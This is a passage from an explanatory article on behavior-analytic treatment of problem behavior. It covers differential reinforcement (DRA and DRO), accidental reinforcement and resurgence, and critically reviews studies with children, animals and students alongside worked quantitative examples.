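The formula almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but it predicted the size poorly. If both responses are reinforced equally often, with 30 seconds of reinforcement for the alternative and 10 seconds for the problem behavior, the alternative should make up 75% of responses. Justin still misbehaved more than he complied, while Lana stopped being aggressive altogether. Justin also had to do what he was told, which is more work than asking for a toy, so effort might explain part of the difference.

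Athens and Vollmer concluded that combining the dimensions, as they did for George and Clark, had the largest and most consistent effect. But neither boy received a treatment that changed only one dimension, and none of the other five received the full combination, so George and Clark may have been easier to treat. George's therapists also blocked his blows to protect themselves. Blocking can suppress aggression by itself, although it hadn't reduced George's during his functional analysis.

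At follow-up, one month later for George and two months later for Clark, neither boy showed any problem behavior, including in sessions run by their teachers. Before the study, Clark's behavior had been so severe that he was the only pupil in his classroom. Afterwards, he returned to a class with four others.

Reprimands were a reinforcer for Kenneth, but in a separate test he played with whichever blocks brought praise in about 98% of sessions. His teacher could therefore reduce his hitting while still reprimanding him for it, by making it much more enjoyable for him to hand her a card.

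### Other attempts without extinction

If the therapist doesn't use extinction, the alternative response needs to earn better reinforcement than the problem behavior. A child has little reason to replace hitting with a request that brings no better result. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* reports that problem behavior rose by an average of 17.4% in the 11 cases where both responses earned the same reinforcer.

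Therapists can also reinforce hitting less often. Athens and Vollmer describe a 2000 experiment by Worsdell and colleagues in which every request was reinforced, but participants had to engage in problem behavior more and more times to get the reinforcer. Four of the five participants shifted toward requests. For two participants, though, the requirement reached 20 responses, and by then their problem behavior was reinforced so rarely that the condition was close to extinction.

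When problem behavior gets a child out of work, rewarding compliance with a break plus something else seems to help more than offering the break alone. Piazza and colleagues (1997) found that problem behavior fell in two of three people when compliance earned a break with preferred items and problem behavior earned only a break. Lalli and colleagues (1999) found that rewarding compliance with food worked better than rewarding it with a break in every participant, even though problem behavior still let them escape. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) found that rewarding compliance could shift people away from problem behavior while escape remained available.

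The formula explains why rewarding compliance with a break works so poorly. The boy has to finish a sum to earn the break, but he can get the same reinforcer immediately by hitting himself. Food gives him a different reinforcer for complying. The food example also shows that the alternative doesn't always have to produce the reinforcer that maintained the problem behavior, as long as it produces something the person values more.

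Children differ in which dimension of reinforcement matters most to them, so some researchers test this before treatment. In *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*, four autistic children treated at home chose between cards or colored lights that led to different reinforcers. One might bring a favorite toy after a delay and another a less preferred toy immediately. The researchers then tried two treatments with each child. One favored requests over problem behavior on the dimension the child cared about most, and the other did so on the dimension the child cared about least. In one of two-year-old Dominick's treatments, a request got him a preferred item immediately and problem behavior got it after 40 seconds. In the other, a request got him 35 seconds with the item and problem behavior got him 10.

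Both treatments reduced problem behavior in all four children, but the baseline had deliberately reinforced problem behavior more than requests. Some of the improvement must have come from removing that advantage, so the study doesn't show that preliminary testing is unnecessary, or what a modest difference would do for a child who starts with equal reinforcement for both responses. Problem behavior during a delay also restarted the delay, so a child who kept hitting might wait a long time. Athens and Vollmer had avoided restarting their delays because they thought doing so would come too close to extinction.

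Kunnavatana and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Parameters of Reinforcement to Reduce Problem Behavior without Extinction*, found such tests more useful. Treatment worked for all three participants when it favored the alternative on the dimension they were most sensitive to, but it worked less well for two of them when it used the dimension they were least sensitive to. The tests used arbitrary responses such as touching a switch. Morlino (2023), in *Comparison of Paramater Heirarchy Assessments with Arbitary and Clinically Relevant Behavior*, found that rankings from arbitrary responses didn't agree with rankings from the behavior clinicians wanted to change. It may be quicker to start by strongly favoring the alternative on every dimension and then drop the ones a family finds hard to keep up.

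### History, danger and mistakes

The formula describes how behavior should settle under present conditions, and the past enters only through the bias b. The seven children's preference for problem behavior under equal reinforcement may well reflect years in which it worked better than asking. History can also help. After Justin had spent time in conditions that favored compliance, his therapists returned him to equal reinforcement three times. Problem behavior overtook compliance again the first time in the duration experiment, but it stayed less frequent than compliance the other two times. This lasting improvement is good for Justin, but it weakens the evidence that differences in reinforcement caused the change.

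Reinforcing an alternative can also make a child hit less now but make the hitting harder to eliminate later, and matching describes only the first effect. In *Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior Increases Resistance to Extinction*, Mace, McComas and colleagues (2010) found that problem behavior persisted longer under extinction after DRA when the extra reinforcers had been given in the same setting where problem behavior was reinforced. Problem behavior was less persistent when therapists taught the alternative in a separate setting.

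A more basic problem is that some behavior is dangerous even at 20% of responses. For a child who gouges his eyes, even one response could be too many. Adults often can't withhold all reinforcement, which is the reason for reinforcing the behavior less instead of not at all. Someone has to grab the child's hand, and if he wants physical contact, that reinforces the gouging. Athens and Vollmer suggest keeping such contact brief and dull and giving much longer, warmer attention for a request. They wouldn't recommend a delay in this case, since waiting 60 seconds would leave the eye unprotected. They told George's and Clark's teachers to step in immediately if either boy attacked a classmate or seemed likely to cause serious harm.

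Caregivers also reinforce problem behavior by mistake. The variable-interval schedules in the seven-child study imitated this to some extent, because some hits were reinforced and some requests weren't. *Effects of Treatment Integrity Failures During Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior* (St Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman, 2010) compared two kinds of mistake, first in a laboratory task and then with children at school. In the laboratory, reinforcing problem behavior did more damage than failing to reinforce the alternative, and the order in which people experienced the conditions mattered. The work with children confirmed that the two mistakes together were harmful and that order mattered.

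Counting mistakes can understate the problem, because parents tend to give in when things are at their worst. Suppose the boy's card always gets him a 30-second break, and his mother ignores nine hits but gives up on the worksheet for 20 minutes after the tenth. She has followed the plan for 90% of the hits, but hitting has gotten him an average of 120 seconds of break per hit, four times what he gets for using the card.

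## Rewarding the absence of a behavior

Functional communication training requires a response to teach, but sometimes a caregiver knows only what she wants a child to stop doing. With differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO), she gives a reinforcer whenever the problem behavior hasn't occurred for a set time. *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement* (O'Neill, Rey and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedure to the psychologist George Reynolds, whose laboratory paper *Behavioral contrast* appeared in 1961.

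In DRA, the boy gets a break for handing over his card. In DRO, he gets one for not hitting himself, whatever he does instead, such as drawing, humming or falling asleep.

The IRIS Center's *differential reinforcement of alternative behavior*, a guide for educators, describes differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) as reinforcement for all behaviors except the undesired one. This assumes that a reward reinforces whatever behavior is occurring when it arrives, which researchers dispute. If a boy is humming when he gets a break, the break has reinforced humming only if he hums more afterwards.

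### Versions of the rule

Whole-interval DRO requires the problem behavior to be absent for the entire interval, while momentary DRO requires only that it be absent at the instant the interval ends. If the behavior occurs during a whole-interval schedule, the therapist restarts the interval immediately on a resetting schedule. On a non-resetting schedule, she lets the interval run out, gives no reward, and then starts the next one.

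Suppose the interval is ten seconds and the boy hits himself once, at second 4.

| Version | What the therapist does | Earliest reinforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-interval, resetting | Restarts the timer at second 4 | Second 14 |
| Whole-interval, non-resetting | Gives nothing at second 10 and starts a new interval | Second 20 |
| Momentary | Checks only at second 10, when he isn't hitting himself | Second 10 |

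On the non-resetting schedule, he would lose nothing more by hitting himself again between second 4 and second 10. On the momentary schedule, he could hit himself for nine seconds out of every ten and still earn every break. The resetting schedule avoids both problems, but O'Neill and colleagues point out that somebody has to watch him constantly. Only a timer reminds the adult to deliver the reinforcer, whereas a child who holds out a card is hard to miss. Behaviorist Book Club, summarizing a 2016 review by Jessel and Ingvarsson, calls the momentary version easier to run than the whole-interval one.

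The interval also has to be short enough for the child to earn something. Suppose he hits himself at random moments, r times a second on average, and treatment hasn't changed this yet. On a resetting schedule with an interval of T seconds, his average wait for a reinforcer, in seconds, is

(e^(rT) − 1)/r

where e is about 2.718. For a boy who hits himself six times a minute, r is 0.1. He would wait about 6 seconds with a 5-second interval, 17 seconds with a 10-second interval, and more than three minutes with a 30-second interval. With a one-minute interval he would wait over an hour, so he would have almost no chance to learn that not hitting himself gets him anything.

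O'Neill and colleagues report that clinicians often start with an interval shorter than the average gap between responses before treatment. For this boy, that means less than ten seconds. Other cases allow longer intervals. *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring* used 30 seconds for autistic children's repetitive behavior. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes an Italian prison where men earned one token for each day without aggression, self-injury or property destruction.

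### Screaming when the interval ends

Suppose the girl's teacher tries a ten-second resetting schedule. The girl hits herself to get attention, so the teacher ignores each hit and gives her attention once she has gone ten seconds without hitting herself.

- Second 0: The teacher starts the timer while the girl is drawing.
- Second 3: The girl hits her head and looks up. The teacher doesn't react, and restarts the timer.
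- Second 10: The girl, who hasn't hit herself again, starts screaming.
- Second 13: Ten seconds have passed since the hit. The teacher comes over and says "Nice hands!" while the girl is still screaming.
- Second 18: The teacher walks away and starts the timer again. The girl is quiet.
- Second 26: The girl screams again.
- Second 28: Another ten seconds have passed without a hit, and the teacher comes back in the middle of the scream.

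The teacher has followed the plan exactly, and twice her attention has come during a scream. If the girl screams more as a result, the attention has reinforced screaming. Her screaming could then keep increasing, because the more she screams, the more likely she is to be screaming when the next interval ends. But drawing quietly would get her the same attention with less effort, so a few intervals that happen to end in silence could lead her to scream less.

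Behavior analysts call this accidental, or adventitious, reinforcement. B. F. Skinner proposed the idea in 1948 after giving pigeons food at fixed times regardless of what they did. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) recount that the birds developed odd habits, such as turning counterclockwise or tossing their heads. Skinner thought each bird was repeating whatever it had been doing when food arrived.

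Later researchers who recorded pigeons' behavior more systematically found that the birds behaved much alike, which is hard to explain by chance. In one experiment, pigeons tended to direct their movements at the wall around the food hopper, even when being near the hopper in the last three seconds before food was due canceled the food.

Skinner's pigeons got food on a timer rather than on a DRO schedule, so the food could follow any behavior. On a resetting DRO schedule run without errors, food can't come right after the problem behavior, so it is more likely to follow other responses.

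Jessel, Borrero and Becraft (2015) tested whether differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) increases other behavior in 13 college students. Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential reinforcement of other behavior increases untargeted behavior* reprints their abstract. The students could make two responses, a target and another that the computer program was not set to reinforce. The program changed the consequences of the target response without notice, using DRO, extinction or reinforcers at fixed times. All 13 students made more of the other response than of the target in at least one exposure to DRO. The other response rose slightly during extinction but never overtook the target, and seven students never made it when reinforcers came at fixed times.

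Other behavior can overtake the target without becoming more frequent, because DRO also makes the target fall. In *"Other" behavior and the DRO*, Hangen, Romero and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with five children, and other behavior rose in at least one DRO condition for each child. However, one kind of other behavior was more frequent under extinction, when there were no reinforcers to strengthen it by accident. They suggest that the increases during DRO may also come from extinction, which tends to make behavior more varied. The girl may have started screaming simply because hitting had stopped working.

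The effect may also be brief. In *Adventitious reinforcement during long‐duration DRO exposure*, Rey, Betz and colleagues (2020) kept people on DRO for longer than earlier researchers had. The other response increased, but the increase usually didn't last.

These experiments counted extra responses, not new problem behaviors, so they don't show how often new problem behaviors occur. Ingvarsson and Fernandez use "rare and fleeting" to describe a related but different effect, in which reinforcers delivered on a timer accidentally keep an old response going. Screaming like the girl's is therefore a real possibility, but we don't know how often it happens. Her teacher can guard against it by counting screams as well as hits and restarting the timer after either.

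### Why DRO reduces behavior

Extinction is one explanation for why DRO reduces a behavior. If hitting no longer brings attention, it should decrease even if the reinforcers for not hitting do nothing. *Analysis of the reinforcement and extinction components in DRO contingencies with self-injury* (Mazaleski, Iwata and colleagues, 1993) examined the two components separately in three women with developmental disabilities. According to Behaviorist Book Club, attention maintained the women's self-injury, and DRO worked only when therapists also withheld attention for it.

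This suggests that extinction was necessary for these women, but it may not be the whole explanation. A woman who can get attention immediately by hitting herself has little reason to wait for it. DRO can also work where therapists can't use extinction. In a case from 1990, described in an abstract that Behaviorist Book Club reprints, Cowdery and colleagues treated a nine-year-old boy with severe, longstanding self-injury. They found that nothing in his surroundings maintained his scratching, so they had no attention or break to withhold, but DRO still worked. Rey and colleagues also found that DRO reduced the target response more than their control conditions did, including extinction.

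Another explanation is that DRO strengthens other responses, which then replace the problem behavior. Rey and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because the target response stayed low after the other response had faded. But their students had only two options on the screen, so they may have been doing something the computer couldn't record, such as counting seconds.

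A 1971 rat experiment summarized by Behaviorist Book Club shows how difficult the comparison is. Each rat on DRO had a partner that got food at the same times whatever it did. Lever pressing fell to near zero in the DRO rats and fell less in their partners. But the partners could get food just after a press, which may have kept them pressing. The rats also began to wait by the food cup, though waiting didn't clearly help or hinder the reduction in pressing.

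DRO could also work through the loss of an expected reinforcer. If the boy hits himself at second 9 of a ten-second resetting interval, a break that was one second away is now ten seconds away. If that loss stops him, DRO is a form of negative punishment, even though he only ever receives breaks. This fits Rey and colleagues' finding that DRO worked better than a matched timer, where responding did not delay the reinforcers. They concluded that the reduction probably depends on how easily people can detect the DRO rule.

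In *Rules and Statements of Reinforcer Loss in Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior*, Iannaccone, Hagopian and colleagues (2019) studied these rules and statements in the treatment of severe problem behavior. They cite earlier work in which telling people the rule made DRO more effective. That finding fits the loss account, but knowing the rule should also help a child who is trying to earn the reinforcer rather than avoid losing it. A better test would keep the schedule the same and tell some children that hitting will lose them the reinforcer and others that ten seconds without hitting will earn it.

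Losing a reinforcer doesn't always suppress behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite research in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signaled food, even when pecking canceled the food. The signal itself seems to have drawn the pecks. DRO might fail in the same way with a child who becomes agitated whenever he sees his snack coming.

When other people reinforce the behavior, extinction probably accounts for much of the reduction under differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO). When the behavior produces its own reinforcement, losing the DRO reward is a more likely explanation. In that case, a therapist who chooses DRO to avoid punishment may be using a mild form of punishment.

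### How well it works and when clinicians choose it

Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues (1993), in *The role of attention in the treatment of attention-maintained self-injurious behavior*, called differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) "probably the most widely used treatment procedure for behavior problems". They also thought it had potentially serious limitations and tested giving attention on a timer instead.

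In *Differential Reinforcement of Other Behaviors to Treat Challenging Behaviors Among Children*, Weston, Hodges and Davis (2018) found 45 studies of DRO with autistic people and assessed the quality of the studies. *Differential Reinforcement Brief Packet* (Savage, 2024) presents differential reinforcement as an evidence-based practice for autism, but that label also covers DRA, so little can be inferred from it about DRO alone.

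*Efficacy of differential reinforcement of other behaviors therapy for tic disorder* pools eight studies with a total of 79 children. Tics per minute fell by 10.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.79 to 14.71. Researchers commonly call 0.8 a large effect, and this one is probably so much larger in large part because the measurements varied little within each small study. None of the studies had a control group, and the review rates the evidence as relatively weak.

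Few studies compare DRO directly with DRA, and those are small. Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential Reinforcement* describes a 2020 study by Hedquist and Roscoe of three autistic children with automatically reinforced repetitive behavior. DRA reduced the behavior more, and more consistently, than DRO, and the children also spent more time on their tasks under DRA. Behaviorist Book Club's *Alternative response training, differential reinforcement of other behavior, and extinction* describes a 1976 experiment with three squirrel monkeys, in which reinforcing a specific alternative reduced lever pressing faster and more thoroughly than DRO or extinction.

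DRO can still work when the people running it make some mistakes. O'Neill and colleagues had adults click a button for points, then switched them to a two-second resetting DRO with deliberate errors. At 80% accuracy, the program rewarded about one click in five and withheld about one earned point in five. DRO worked for most of the 11 participants at 60% accuracy or better and failed for most at 40% or below.

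The result at 60% is surprising, because someone who clicked once a second would have earned about 24 points a minute, compared with 18 for not clicking. Each session began with the error-free version, which may have protected participants from the effects of later errors. O'Neill and colleagues excluded two people whose clicking didn't fall under error-free DRO, so the results apply only to people for whom it already worked.

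Clinicians have good reason to choose DRO for automatically reinforced behavior, such as some scratching, because FCT doesn't suit it. DRO also requires less of the learner at first. *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* started all its dogs on DRO, with the owner coming back after a period without problem behavior. The researchers thought a dog was more likely to earn its owner's return this way than by performing one specified behavior. Convenience mattered in the Italian prison, where the warden had approved DRO, it was relatively easy to run, and staff only had to hand out tokens once a day.

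DRO is a weaker choice for the boy with the worksheet because, like breaks on a timer, it wouldn't teach him a request he could use with a new teacher.

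## Why old behavior returns when the alternative stops paying

Suppose the boy has used his break card for two months and hasn't hit himself in weeks. Then a substitute teacher ignores the card all morning. By lunchtime he is hitting himself again, even though hitting hasn't gotten him a break since treatment began.

Resurgence is the return of an earlier behavior when reinforcement of its replacement stops or worsens. It can be sensible, as when a driver goes back to the old road because a new bridge has closed. But it is a serious problem for any treatment that depends on an alternative response, since adults will sometimes fail to reinforce that response.

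Old behavior can return for other reasons too, and each has its own name.

| Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resurgence | The replacement earns less or nothing | A substitute teacher ignores the card |
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes after extinction | The boy hits himself on the first day after a long holiday |
| Renewal | The setting changes | He stopped hitting himself in the clinic but starts again at home |
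| Reinstatement | The old reinforcer turns up again for free | An adult gives him a long break for no reason, and he hits himself when work resumes |
| Extinction burst | A behavior increases because its own reinforcement has just stopped | He hits himself more on the first day that hitting no longer earns a break |

An extinction burst comes at the start of treatment, while the other kinds of increase can occur after the behavior has fallen. In practice they are hard to separate. For example, when a substitute teacher ignores the card a student uses to ask for something, asking is no longer reinforced, but the setting has also changed because the teacher is different.

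### The three-phase experiment

Researchers usually study resurgence in three phases. They reinforce a target response, then stop reinforcing it while they reinforce an alternative, and finally stop reinforcing the alternative too. Resurgence is an increase in the target response during the last phase.

*Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement with 49 rats. For 25 sessions, pressing one lever produced food on a variable-interval schedule averaging 10 seconds, and the rats came to press it about 47 times a minute. For the next 13 sessions, that lever produced nothing and a second lever produced food. Neither lever produced food in the last seven sessions. Among rats whose second lever had produced food in all 13 middle sessions, pressing on the first lever rose sharply as soon as the second lever stopped producing food,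 then declined.

An increase in the target response could also mean that the animal is trying every available response. A person whose vending machine has failed may press all the buttons, including ones that never worked. Researchers can check for this by adding an inactive response, one that has never produced a reward. Sweeney and Shahan (2015) did this with human adults in *Resurgence of target responding does not exceed increases in inactive responding*, and found that the target response increased no more than the inactive one. Some of what looks like resurgence in people may therefore be general variation in behavior.

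### The founding studies

In 1970, Harold Leitenberg, Richard Rawson and Kenneth Bath reported that reinforcing a competing response made rats give up an old one faster, but that the old response partly recovered when the reinforcement stopped. Rawson, Leitenberg and colleagues tested two explanations for this in *Recovery of extinction responding in rats following discontinuation of reinforcement* (1977).

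Two explanations for the return of old behavior were adapted from an older argument over why punished behavior recovers. The first builds on Estes's suggestion that an animal that stops responding because of shock never learns that the response no longer produces food. Reinforcing an alternative might have the same effect. A rat that switches to a second lever makes few unrewarded presses on the first, so its old response hardly undergoes extinction. The second explanation is that food from the second lever becomes a signal that the first lever doesn't work. When that food stops, the rat behaves as if the first lever might work again.

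In one experiment, 40 rats learned to press a lever for food. For the next five sessions, Rawson and colleagues gave some of them food for pressing a second lever and physically prevented others from pressing at all. Then all the rats had five sessions with both levers present and no food.

| Treatment in the middle phase | Presses on the old lever during treatment | Presses on the old lever afterwards |
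|---|---|---|
| Extinction alone | 1,339 | 125 |
| Extinction, with food for a second lever | 318 | 702 |
| Levers removed | None possible | 596 |
| Rats kept out of the chamber | None possible | 704 |

Pressing on the old lever recovered about as much in rats that had earned food on the second lever as in rats that hadn't been able to press, as the first explanation predicts. But the rats that had earned food on the second lever made 1,020 unrewarded presses on the old one over both phases, compared with 1,464 for extinction alone. If each press were a blow to the head, reinforcing an alternative would have prevented about 30% of the blows, despite the resurgence.

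The similar totals could have come from different processes, so Rawson and colleagues tested the signal explanation. They gave half of another group of rats food on both levers from the start. For these rats, food from the second lever couldn't signal that the first had stopped working, because they had also received it while the first still worked. The old response still came back, and it was stronger relative to its original level than in rats trained on one lever.

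That result counts against the signal explanation, but it doesn't prove that resurgence requires incomplete extinction. In *Resurgence of previously reinforced behavior during extinction* (1983), the psychologist Robert Epstein stopped reinforcing pigeons' key pecks and let the pecking die down before he reinforced a different movement. When he stopped reinforcing that movement, the birds pecked the key again. They had already pecked many times without reinforcement, so a lack of that experience can't fully explain why they resumed.

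### How often it happens in treatment

Therapists are more likely to make a child wait longer or do more work before honoring a request, which is called schedule thinning, than to suddenly stop honoring requests altogether. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) studied schedule thinning in 20 people aged 2 to 19, most of whom had an intellectual disability. All had received functional communication training with extinction for severe destructive behavior.

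Across 25 consecutive courses of treatment, therapists reduced the rate, amount or quality of reinforcement at 111 steps. Some people had more than one course because their behavior had more than one function. Destructive behavior resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 courses (76%), and at 47 of the 111 steps (42%).

| What maintained the destructive behavior | Courses with resurgence | Steps with resurgence |
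|---|---|---|
| Escape | 8 of 8 (100%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Favorite items or activities | 6 of 9 (67%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Attention | 3 of 4 (75%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| Control over what other people did | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Attention and favorite items together | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Among the larger groups, the escape group had the highest rate of resurgence, perhaps because thinning meant giving these children more work, while the others mostly had to wait longer. But the groups are small, and resurgence had more chances to occur in courses with more steps. The children who wanted attention had nearly seven steps per course, and those who wanted favorite items had fewer than three.

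The scoring rule was also liberal. Briggs and colleagues compared up to three sessions after each step with up to five sessions before it, and counted resurgence if the highest rate afterwards was at all above the highest rate before. If a child hit someone once after five sessions with no hitting, that would count as resurgence.

If thinning had no effect and the rates in these eight sessions varied at random, the highest rate would come from the last three sessions 37.5% of the time (3 in 8), close to the 42% that Briggs and colleagues found. The real chance rate could be lower, because many sessions probably had no destructive behavior and ties didn't count, or higher for steps with fewer than five earlier sessions. A comparison with steps where the therapists changed nothing would have shown how many increases to expect without thinning.

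The size of the increases is better evidence that thinning mattered. At steps with resurgence, the highest rate of destructive behavior before the change averaged 13% of its level before treatment. Afterwards it averaged 66%, about five times as high. (Briggs and colleagues call this a 44% reduction from baseline, but their 66% figure implies 34%.) At 8 of the 47 steps, the behavior reached or exceeded its average level before treatment. These averages include only steps where the behavior increased, so they don't show what to expect from a typical step.

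The 76% for resurgence can't be compared directly with the 12% of cases in which Lerman and Iwata found extinction bursts when extinction was combined with other procedures, because the two have different thresholds. An extinction burst has to exceed the level of the behavior while it still earned reinforcement, whereas resurgence only has to exceed the much lower level that treatment has produced.

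The increase was temporary in every case. But the therapists were highly trained and worked in a specialist clinic, so they were well placed to keep withholding the reinforcer when the old behavior returned. A parent who gives in at that point reinforces the old behavior, which may then last.

*Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* reports similar figures from later patients. Resurgence occurred in 15 of 25 courses (60%) with one method of thinning and in 9 of 13 (69%) with another.

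### Behavioral momentum

Behavioral momentum theory compares a behavior to a moving object. The rate of responding is like velocity, and the rate of reinforcement in the setting is like mass, so a behavior is harder to stop in a setting with a higher rate of reinforcement.

Timothy Shahan and Mary Sweeney applied the theory to resurgence in 2011. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a later version of their equation for practitioners:

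Bt/B0 = 10^[−t(c + dr + pRa) / (r + Ra)^0.5]

Bt is the rate of the old behavior after t sessions of extinction, and B0 is its rate before treatment. r is the rate of reinforcement for the old behavior before treatment, and Ra is the rate of reinforcement for the alternative during treatment. The top of the fraction contains everything that disrupts the old behavior: c is the effect of breaking the link between the behavior and its reinforcer, dr is the effect of losing the old reinforcers, and pRa is the effect of competition from the alternative. The bottom of the fraction is the mass.

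Reinforcing the alternative disrupts the old behavior, but it also adds to the old behavior's mass because it occurs in the same setting. When the reinforcement stops, the disruption ends but the added mass remains.

Suppose the boy used to get 60 breaks an hour by hitting himself and now gets 60 with his card. For illustration, let c be 1, d be 0.001 and p be 0.05. The equation predicts that hitting will fall to 1.4% of its original rate after five sessions. If the card stops working in session 6, it predicts that hitting will return to 26%, compared with 15% if he had gone through six sessions of extinction without ever having a card. This agrees with the finding by Mace and colleagues that reinforcing an alternative can make problem behavior persist longer under extinction.

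The equation overestimates the benefit of longer treatment. It predicts that if the boy uses his card for 20 sessions before it fails, hitting will return to only about 1% of its original rate. Shahan and colleagues explain that longer treatment reduces resurgence only slightly in rats under highly controlled conditions, and two clinical studies found no useful benefit.

Momentum theory also predicts that richly reinforced behavior will be harder to extinguish. But in an experiment by Craig and Shahan, rats that had earned food at a higher rate pressed less during extinction than rats that had earned it at a lower rate, as long as the second lever produced no food either.

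Another result fits the theory better. *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* found less resurgence when the old behavior had earned fewer reinforcers before treatment. The theory also predicts that reinforcing the alternative less often will reduce resurgence. In the laboratory it tends to do so but, according to Shahan and colleagues, only because the old behavior falls less during treatment.

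### Resurgence as a choice

Shahan and Craig (2016), in *Resurgence as Choice*, explain the return of old behavior without the idea of mass. They propose that people divide their behavior between the old and new responses according to each response's current value, much as the matching law describes. That value depends on the reinforcement the response has produced, with recent sessions counting most.

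In the simplest version, the current session has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, the one before that 1/3, and so on. Dividing each weight by the total makes them add up to 1. The value of a response is then the weighted average of its reinforcement rates across sessions. In the full theory, the reinforcement rate also affects how quickly the weights of older sessions fall.

The rate of the old response is

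B1 = kV1 / (V1 + V2 + 1/A)

where V1 and V2 are the values of the old and new responses, and k is the highest possible rate. A stands for how strongly the available reinforcement stirs the person to respond at all, and it equals a(V1 + V2), where a is a constant. As both values fall, 1/A grows, and the person increasingly does something else.

Suppose hitting earns the boy 60 breaks an hour in sessions 1 to 3 and none after that. The card earns 60 an hour in sessions 4 to 6, then stops earning breaks. Let k be 100 hits an hour and a be 0.01.

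| Session | What earns breaks | Value of hitting | Value of the card | Hitting's share of value | Predicted hits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Card | 31.2 | 28.8 | 52% | 51 |
| 5 | Card | 20.6 | 39.4 | 34% | 33 |
| 6 | Card | 15.1 | 44.9 | 25% | 24 |
| 7 | Nothing | 11.8 | 25.1 | 32% | 30 |
| 8 | Nothing | 9.6 | 17.3 | 36% | 31 |

No one has reinforced hitting since session 3, so its value continues to fall between sessions 6 and 7. But the card loses value much faster, because its successes were recent and today's failure has the greatest weight. Hitting's share therefore rises, and so does the predicted number of hits.

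The theory also explains why longer treatment helps so little. The weight of an old session shrinks more and more slowly as time passes, so the days when hitting worked always have some influence on behavior.

However, the original version has trouble explaining the effects of treatments that alternate between sessions where the alternative works and sessions where it doesn't. Shahan and colleagues found that alternating eliminated resurgence in rats when the two kinds of session were equally long. By the end, these rats and the comparison group had gone equally long without earning food from the old lever, so the difference in resurgence must have depended on something else the rats had learned.

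Their revised theory adds two terms for what the presence or absence of reinforcement signals. One shifts predicted behavior toward the alternative while it is being reinforced, and the other shifts it toward neither response when that reinforcement stops. With five adjustable numbers, the revised theory accounted for 94% of the variation in their results. It still predicted too small an increase in the old response during the shortest sessions without food, and too much rise and fall when the sessions were equal.

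Another problem for the choice theory is that it describes laboratory rats well but may not describe patients. In rats, the old response increases exponentially with the size of the cut in reinforcement. *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* looked for the same relation in patients and didn't find it with either method of thinning. A real relation might have been hard to detect, though, because there were so few patients and therapists could respond to how each one was doing.

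### Resurgence as a change of context

Mark Bouton, a psychologist who studies extinction, treats resurgence as a form of renewal. In an ordinary renewal experiment, the physical setting changes. For example, in *Effects of punishing target response during extinction on resurgence and renewal* (2020), zebrafish got food for a response in one setting, stopped getting it in another, and were then returned to the first.

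Bouton treats the pattern of reinforcement as a context in itself. The boy learned that hitting worked when it earned breaks, and that it didn't work when his card earned them instead. When neither earns a break, he is in a third context, and the lesson that hitting doesn't work may not carry over to it.

This resembles the signal explanation that Rawson and colleagues rejected, but it is compatible with their result. It only requires the rat to find the test different from the conditions in which the old lever stopped working, not to think that the original conditions have returned. Losing food from the second lever makes the test different, whatever happened during training.

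The account predicts that anything that makes the test more like treatment will reduce resurgence. *Cues Associated with Alternative Reinforcement can Attenuate Resurgence* (Trask, 2017) provides some support, since a cue that had accompanied food for the alternative behavior could later weaken resurgence.

A 2018 experiment tested this account against Shahan and Craig's choice theory. Rats first learned to earn one kind of food with one response. In some treatment sessions, that response no longer worked and a new one earned a second kind of food. In others, the old response was unavailable and the new one earned a third kind. During the final test, free food of the second kind weakened resurgence, but free food of the third kind didn't. Both had been rewards for the new response, but only the second had been present while the rats were learning that the old response no longer worked. The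 experimenters concluded that the choice theory couldn't explain this result.

The main weakness of the context account is that it has no equation for predicting how different two situations must be before the old behavior returns, or how much of it will return. One can explain resurgence by saying that the person noticed a change, or its absence by saying that the situations were similar enough. This makes the account harder to refute than the other two theories and less useful to a therapist who wants to know whether a 30-second wait is safe.

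Momentum theory fits the evidence least well so far. Shahan and colleagues have added the context account's main idea to their own theory. Both theories now imply that a boy whose card occasionally fails during treatment may cope better when it fails later. Some methods of preventing resurgence are based on this idea.

### Punishing the old response

Under these theories, punishing the boy's hitting could make him either less or more likely to go back to it when his card stops earning breaks. If punishment lowers the value of hitting, and he remembers the punished sessions, hitting should attract him less. But if punishment stops him from hitting before he learns that it no longer earns breaks, he may have more left to unlearn. And if the punishment ends when the breaks do, his situation changes in two ways instead of one, which could also make him more likely to hit again.

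Experiments haven't settled whether punishing the old behavior makes it less likely to return. Kestner, Redner and colleagues (2015) reinforced an alternative response in two groups of rats and also gave one group mild shocks for the old response. The shocked rats showed less resurgence. In an experiment with undergraduates, however, a sequence of touches that had lost them points came back about as much as one that had stopped earning points, and both came back more than a sequence that had never earned any.

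Adding a penalty seems to speed up the initial reduction. *Resurgence Following Response Cost in a Human-Operant Procedure* (Kestner, Romano and colleagues, 2018) compared two treatments. Both reinforced an alternative and put the old response on extinction, but one added a loss of points. All three participants gave up the old response faster with the penalty. The earlier experiments show, though, that faster suppression doesn't guarantee less resurgence. *A parametric manipulation and meta-analysis of target-response punishment on resurgence* (Martinez-Perez, Ritchey and colleagues, 2024), which returned to the question with people recruited online, still described the earlier results as mixed.

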